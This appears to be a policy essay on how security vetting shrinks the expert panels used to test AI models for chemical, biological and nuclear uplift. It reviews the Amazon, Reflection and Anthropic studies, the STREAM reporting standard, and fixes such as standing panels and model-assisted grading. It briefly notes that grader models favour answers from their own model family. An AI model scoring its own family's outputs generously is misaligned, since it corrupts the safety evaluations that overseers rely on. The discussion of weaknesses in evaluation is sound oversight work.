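An agency could truthfully report that the two agreed on 18 of 20 models, or 90%, but most of those were easy cases. Of the five models that at least one of them considered dangerous enough to designate, they agreed on only three, or 60%. A useful summary would include both figures and explain in general terms why the two disagreed, which it could do without naming a model or publishing a test question.

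The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could start work before a model is finished, and see training records and failed tests that a company might leave out of a report. This would address a gap in the voluntary approach. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported on a further agreement with the companies on 29 September, but according to the ABC News story, the administration still hadn't said by November how it would monitor their compliance.

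Evaluators inside a company would mainly check the company, though. If they could report only to the agency that sent them, the public would still have no way to check the agency. They might also grow close to the company's staff or hope for a job there later. Congress could reduce both problems by rotating evaluators between companies and letting them report confidentially to its committees. GAO could then examine any disagreement over classified results.

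## How restrictions shrink the expert pool and change the measurements

Each rule about who may take part in a hazardous evaluation excludes some qualified people, and a developer that applies several rules may start with hundreds of specialists and finish with a dozen. The average score of so small a panel is less certain than a larger panel's, and it may be too high or too low if the panel's members differ from those excluded.

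### An invented pool of 400 specialists

In a made-up example, 400 people know enough about a subject to take a test on it. A quarter of them are willing, and half of those have no conflict of interest, such as a contract with a rival developer. That leaves 50 people. Of those, 60% meet a nationality rule, which leaves 30, and 40% of the 30 hold the right security clearance. The developer ends up with 12 people, or 3% of the original 400.

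The developer wants to compare a model's score with the average expert's. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval around the panel's average extends in each direction by:

t × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation, n is the number of people, and t is a multiplier from a statistical table. The multiplier is about 2 for a large panel and rises as the panel shrinks, because a few scores give a poor estimate of how widely scores vary. For 12 people, t is 2.20 and the result is 12.7 points.

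| Who remains | People | 95% interval around the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Willing to take part | 100 | ±4.0 points |
| No conflict of interest | 50 | ±5.7 points |
| Meet the nationality rule | 30 | ±7.5 points |
| Hold the clearance | 12 | ±12.7 points |

If a panel of 50 experts averages 40% and the model scores 50%, the true expert average is likely between about 34% and 46%, so the model is clearly above it. With a panel of 12, the range is 27% to 53%, so the developer can't tell whether the model outscores the experts. A panel of 12 has about a 39% chance of missing the true average by more than five points, compared with 8% for a panel of 50. To end up with 50 cleared experts after the same filters, the developer would need to start with nearly 1,700 specialists, and there may not be that many.

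The calculation assumes that the filters are independent, which they probably aren't. Scientists with clearances often work for government laboratories or defence contractors that restrict outside work, so fewer than 12 might remain. More than 12 might remain if people in security work are keener to volunteer.

The developer also needs people to write the questions and grade the answers. If it splits the 12 evenly between writing, taking and grading the test, the human score comes from only four people, and the interval grows to about ±32 points. If all 12 do everything, they will answer some questions they wrote, and their score will be too high.

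### Why a larger panel can still be wrong

Suppose the cleared specialists would average 50% on the test, while the whole field would average 40%. A typical panel of 12 cleared people would score 50%, plus or minus 12.7 points, a range that includes the field's true average. Using 1,200 cleared people would narrow the margin to about one point, but the score would still be 50%, so the range would exclude the true average. If the developer uses 50% as its warning line, it will treat a model that scores 45% as below expert level, even though the model is above the average for the whole field.

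The same kind of selection can make an uplift study understate how much a model helps. Practitioners told McCaslin and colleagues that some organisations might recruit only people with a security clearance, who may know much more about weapons than most attackers. Someone who already knows the answer gains little from a chatbot. Developers that recruit their own employees have a different problem, because those employees are probably better at using AI than a typical attacker and may help each other during the study.

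Selection can affect graders too. A former weapons scientist may score a crude plan low because it falls short of a professional programme, while a police officer who has investigated crude attacks may take it more seriously. Age and employer matter as well. A US-persons rule excludes many of the postdoctoral researchers who do the daily work in American biology laboratories, so the remaining panel is probably older and spends less time doing experiments.

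Experts who trained together or work for the same few employers may make the same mistakes. Statisticians use the formula n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) to estimate how many independent experts a panel of n people is equivalent to, where r is the correlation between any two experts' errors. If r is 0.2, a panel of 12 is equivalent to about 3.8 independent experts and a panel of 50 to only 4.6. At that correlation, no panel can exceed five, however large it is. Recruiting from another country or profession would add more independent opinions than recruiting more people from the same laboratory.

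### How graders' backgrounds affected Amazon's results

Amazon's study with Nemesys Insights, published in July 2026, recruited on a much larger scale. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. The researchers could use the work of 527, about 7.5% of those invited and a quarter of those who registered. They don't say how many of the others knew too much, knew too little or dropped out, and their group sizes add up to 531, not 527. The radiological part had the fewest participants, 120 compared with 135 to 139 in the others, perhaps because few students take a course on radiation without finishing a degree in the field.

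The number of graders is also unclear. The study had 46 technical experts (12 each for chemical and biological plans, and 11 each for radiological and nuclear ones) and 32 operational experts, who specialised in terrorism, organised crime or security work and read plans in all four areas. That makes 78 people, but the paper's conclusion gives 67. The figures agree if the same 11 people graded the radiological and nuclear plans, and Gupta and colleagues say that these two groups largely overlapped. Each of the 11 would then have read about 62 plans, twice as many as a chemist or biologist, and one unusually strict or lenient grader would have affected two sets of results.

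A gain counted as a material improvement only if it was statistically significant, equaled at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both in plans written with the model from the start and in plans revised with its help. Graders also judged whether the model's instruction reached expert level and estimated each plan's chance of success. The researchers compared those estimates with the success rates of past plots.

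| Plans | Material improvement | Model instruction rated expert-level | Chance of delivery, technical experts | Chance of delivery, operational experts | Threshold from past cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 23% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 25% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 25% | 7% |
| Nuclear smuggling | No | 26% | 8% | 14% | 17% |

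Radiological plans improved materially even though their sample was the smallest of the four, so a lack of participants is probably not the whole reason the plans in other areas didn't. The model helped people improve the operational side of chemical plans they had already written, but not the science.

The two kinds of expert disagreed most about biology. Technical experts gave the model-assisted biological plans an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while operational experts gave them 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower average, which was below the 4% threshold. If only operational experts had been available, the result would have been almost five times the threshold.

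Using the lower figure was reasonable, because a plan fails if its biology is wrong, even if the attacker avoids the police. But the disagreement shows how a clearance rule could unintentionally change a result. Many operational experts qualified through a decade or more in the military, intelligence or law enforcement, where clearances are common. Some technical experts were still finishing a PhD, and few doctoral students in biology hold a clearance. Admitting only cleared graders would probably have removed more of the technical experts than of the operational ones.

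The study's precautions also limited what outsiders can learn from it. Technical graders had instructions not to supply missing steps or explain which steps were wrong, and to reflect any errors only in their scores. This kept them from correcting an attack plan, but it means nobody can learn from their comments why they disagreed.

Gupta and colleagues mention no criminal checks, NDAs or clearances for participants or graders, and they don't say whether the survey question about citizenship excluded anyone. The fall from 2,000 registrants to 527 participants therefore doesn't measure how many people security vetting would exclude, but it shows how many people an organiser may have to contact even when the main requirement is that participants know little about the subject.

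Most earlier studies were much smaller. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison, one Anthropic laboratory trial had eight participants, and Amazon's previous biological test used three experts to score 120 prompts. OpenAI limited its 2024 study with Gryphon to 100 people, partly to reduce information hazards.

### Conclusions that rest on very few people

In November 2026, Reflection published a trial of its Beam model in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The 20 participants had no background in science or technology. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a competing model whose weights are also public. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using only their assigned model, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

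Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi users. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but one Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would have been about 1.1. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't establish that, because it had no group working without AI. The result is still somewhat reassuring, because 17 of the 20 participants scored zero and couldn't have done worse without a model. But a developer has to worry about the rare user who succeeds. One of the ten Beam users made some progress, and with so few people, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

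Reflection doesn't attribute its small sample to vetting. It recruited novices, who are easy to find, and its shortage of experts is more evident in the grading. Only one specialist scored the plans, so nobody can calculate how often two graders would have agreed. Nemesys, which had worked on Amazon's study, wrote the scoring guide with its own experts and two outside specialists. They left several key elements out of the guide so that it wouldn't help an attacker. Including or omitting those elements didn't affect a participant's score, so even the score of 56 is hard to interpret.

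Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied on few people at the other end of the range of expertise. On the company's scale from 0 to 4, a 3 means help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Two of Anthropic's three chemists rated the model at about that level, and the third gave it 0. If the two ratings were exactly 3, the median is 3 and the mean is 2, so whether the model appears comparable to a specialist or only saves a specialist some time depends on which average is used. The interval formula gives 2 plus or minus 4.3, which is wider than the whole scale. That formula isn't designed for three ratings on a short scale, but no other formula would extract much information from them.

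Anthropic also points out that no expert has yet given a model a 4, the rating for help comparable to a world-leading expert. For chemistry, this is weak evidence, because even if one chemist in five would have given Mythos 5.1 a 4, a panel of three would include none of them about half the time.

In September 2026, the outside reviewers accepted Anthropic's overall finding but objected to the small number of experts and warned that slow, subjective grading may become impractical as models improve more quickly. They also criticised Anthropic for not asking outsiders to check its chemical and biological conclusions, although it had shown a nearly final version of the model to outside testers for other risks. More chemists would make the ratings more precise, but an outside assessor with access to the unpublished data could help sooner by reading the three chemists' reasons and judging whether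 the dissenter had noticed something the other two missed or had used the model badly.

Another test of Mythos 5.1 shows how much easier it is to recruit when the task isn't about weapons. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, has given an RNA design problem to 57 people since 2018, all from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic could compare the model with all of them. Despite the larger panel, the reviewers doubted that the comparison was fair, because they estimated that the people had received two to ten times the model's resources.

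### Reporting on experts without identifying them

Readers can judge a small or unusual panel only if the developer describes it. In STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state what the graders are qualified in and which institutions they belong to. For full credit, developers must also give the number of graders, how they were recruited and any training they received. They should explain whether graders knew which answers came from a model, how many graders marked each answer, how closely they agreed and how they settled disagreements.

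For a human baseline, developers should report how many people took the test, their qualifications and how they were recruited, including anything likely to bias the sample. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of experts who all come from one research group. A clearance requirement is also likely to bias the sample. Developers should also report the experts' scores with a measure of uncertainty, the time and tools they had, and any difference between their test and the model's. In the pathogen test in the Beam report, for example, each expert answered questions from their own field, but the model had to answer all 100.

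The standard lets developers omit information that would identify individual graders. This is harder than leaving out names. If a developer wrote that its panel included a Brazilian virologist with 12 years' experience at a particular American university, Ana Ferreira's colleagues would recognise her at once. A developer with a small panel can describe the group instead of each person:

| What readers need to know | Likely to identify someone | Safer form |
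| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualifications | Each person's speciality and university | "All have PhDs in chemistry or a related field" |
| Employer | A named team | "Two from government laboratories, one from a university" |
| Experience | Exact years for each person | A range for the whole panel |
| Recruitment | The colleague who recommended them | "Through a contractor's network" |
| Effect of vetting | Who failed which check | The number of people each rule excluded |

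The last row goes beyond what McCaslin and colleagues request. Medical researchers routinely publish how many patients dropped out of a trial at each stage, and AI developers could do the same for experts. If a report stated that 50 people were willing and free of conflicts but only 12 had the right clearance, readers would know that the clearance requirement had excluded about three-quarters of the candidates. If even these figures might expose someone, the developer could give the details to a government AI institute and publish the institute's confirmation, as the standard already allows for sensitive information.

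A developer may also decide that it can't obtain a human baseline. McCaslin and colleagues accept this if the developer explains why and offers another point of comparison. In one of their sample texts, a fictional company blames export controls, which would have limited it to US persons and required approvals taking 6 to 12 months. Such a developer could instead ask a few specialists what score would worry them. This takes less of their time than a full test but provides only their opinion rather than a measured baseline.

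Few developers seem to report this much. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, which predate it. Gupta and colleagues write that no model report had met all the standard's criteria. The standard's first version covers only sets of test questions and offers preliminary advice for uplift studies, so a developer could follow it fully and still say little about the people in the developer's most realistic experiments.

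### Getting more from a small pool

The easiest remedy is to require a clearance only for work that involves classified information. In the invented example, all 50 available specialists could answer the unclassified questions if export law allowed it, and the 12 with clearances could also do the classified part. The developer could then check whether the 12 cleared experts score differently from the other 38 on the unclassified questions. With groups of that size, though, it could reliably detect only a large difference, because the 95% interval for the gap would be about ±13 points.

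A standing panel of cleared experts would help most with comparisons between models. Members would wait for clearance once, rather than delaying each test. The Energy Department's higher level takes at least five months. The developer would also know how strict each member tends to be. Suppose 12 experts rate two models on a 100-point scale, the standard deviation is 20 points for each model, and the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.8. The interval for the difference between the models would be about ±8 points, compared with about ±17 if a new panel of 12 rated the second model. Anthropic already gets some of this benefit, because some biologists have tested both Mythos 5 and the later Mythos 5.1. They rated Mythos 5.1 as no better than Mythos 5.

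If a standing panel is always ten points too strict, the error cancels out when the developer compares two models but remains when the developer compares one model with a fixed threshold. The decision to add safeguards usually depends on such a threshold. Members also get better at using the models, which could make a new model look more capable than it is. Replacing a few members each year would reduce this problem and leave enough old members to compare their ratings with the newcomers'.

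Several developers could share one pool of vetted experts. They already do something like this informally, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Reflection all use SecureBio's questions in their tests, and Nemesys has worked for both Amazon and Reflection. A neutral organisation could vet each expert once and write a standard contract that allows work for competing companies. If that brought back half the people excluded for conflicts of interest in the invented example, there would be 18 cleared experts instead of 12, and the interval would narrow from ±12.7 points to ±9.9.

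The drawback of a shared pool is that every developer would depend on the same experts' judgement. If those experts overlooked one route to a weapon, every company's tests might miss it, and the companies' matching results would look like independent confirmation. Each developer should therefore recruit at least a few people from outside the pool, preferably from a different profession.

AI models can also do some of the grading. Gupta and colleagues suggest having a model score each plan first and experts check the scores, provided someone has compared the method with fully human grading. Suppose a model grades 180 plans and gives them an average of 40 points. Two experts both read a random sample of 36 plans and score them six points higher on average than the model did. The developer can then correct the overall average to 46. If the experts' disagreements with the model have a standard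 deviation of ten points, the interval for that correction is about ±3.4. The experts do 72 readings instead of 360, and fewer people see each plan.

Developers have to choose the grading model carefully. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which models recognised answers from their own family and scored them more generously. Reflection graded some of its biological tests with a jury of three models, all of which were among the 13 it was comparing. A majority vote limits the influence of any one juror, but Reflection could have avoided the problem by choosing jurors from outside the comparison.

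Automated grading also reproduces the views of whoever checks it. If 12 cleared experts underestimate crude attacks, the developer will correct the grading model's scores to match theirs and apply the same mistake to thousands of answers. A random check may miss the one plan in a hundred that would work. Experts should read every plan the grading model scores highly and a random sample of the rest. Some of those experts should come from outside the group that wrote the scoring guide.
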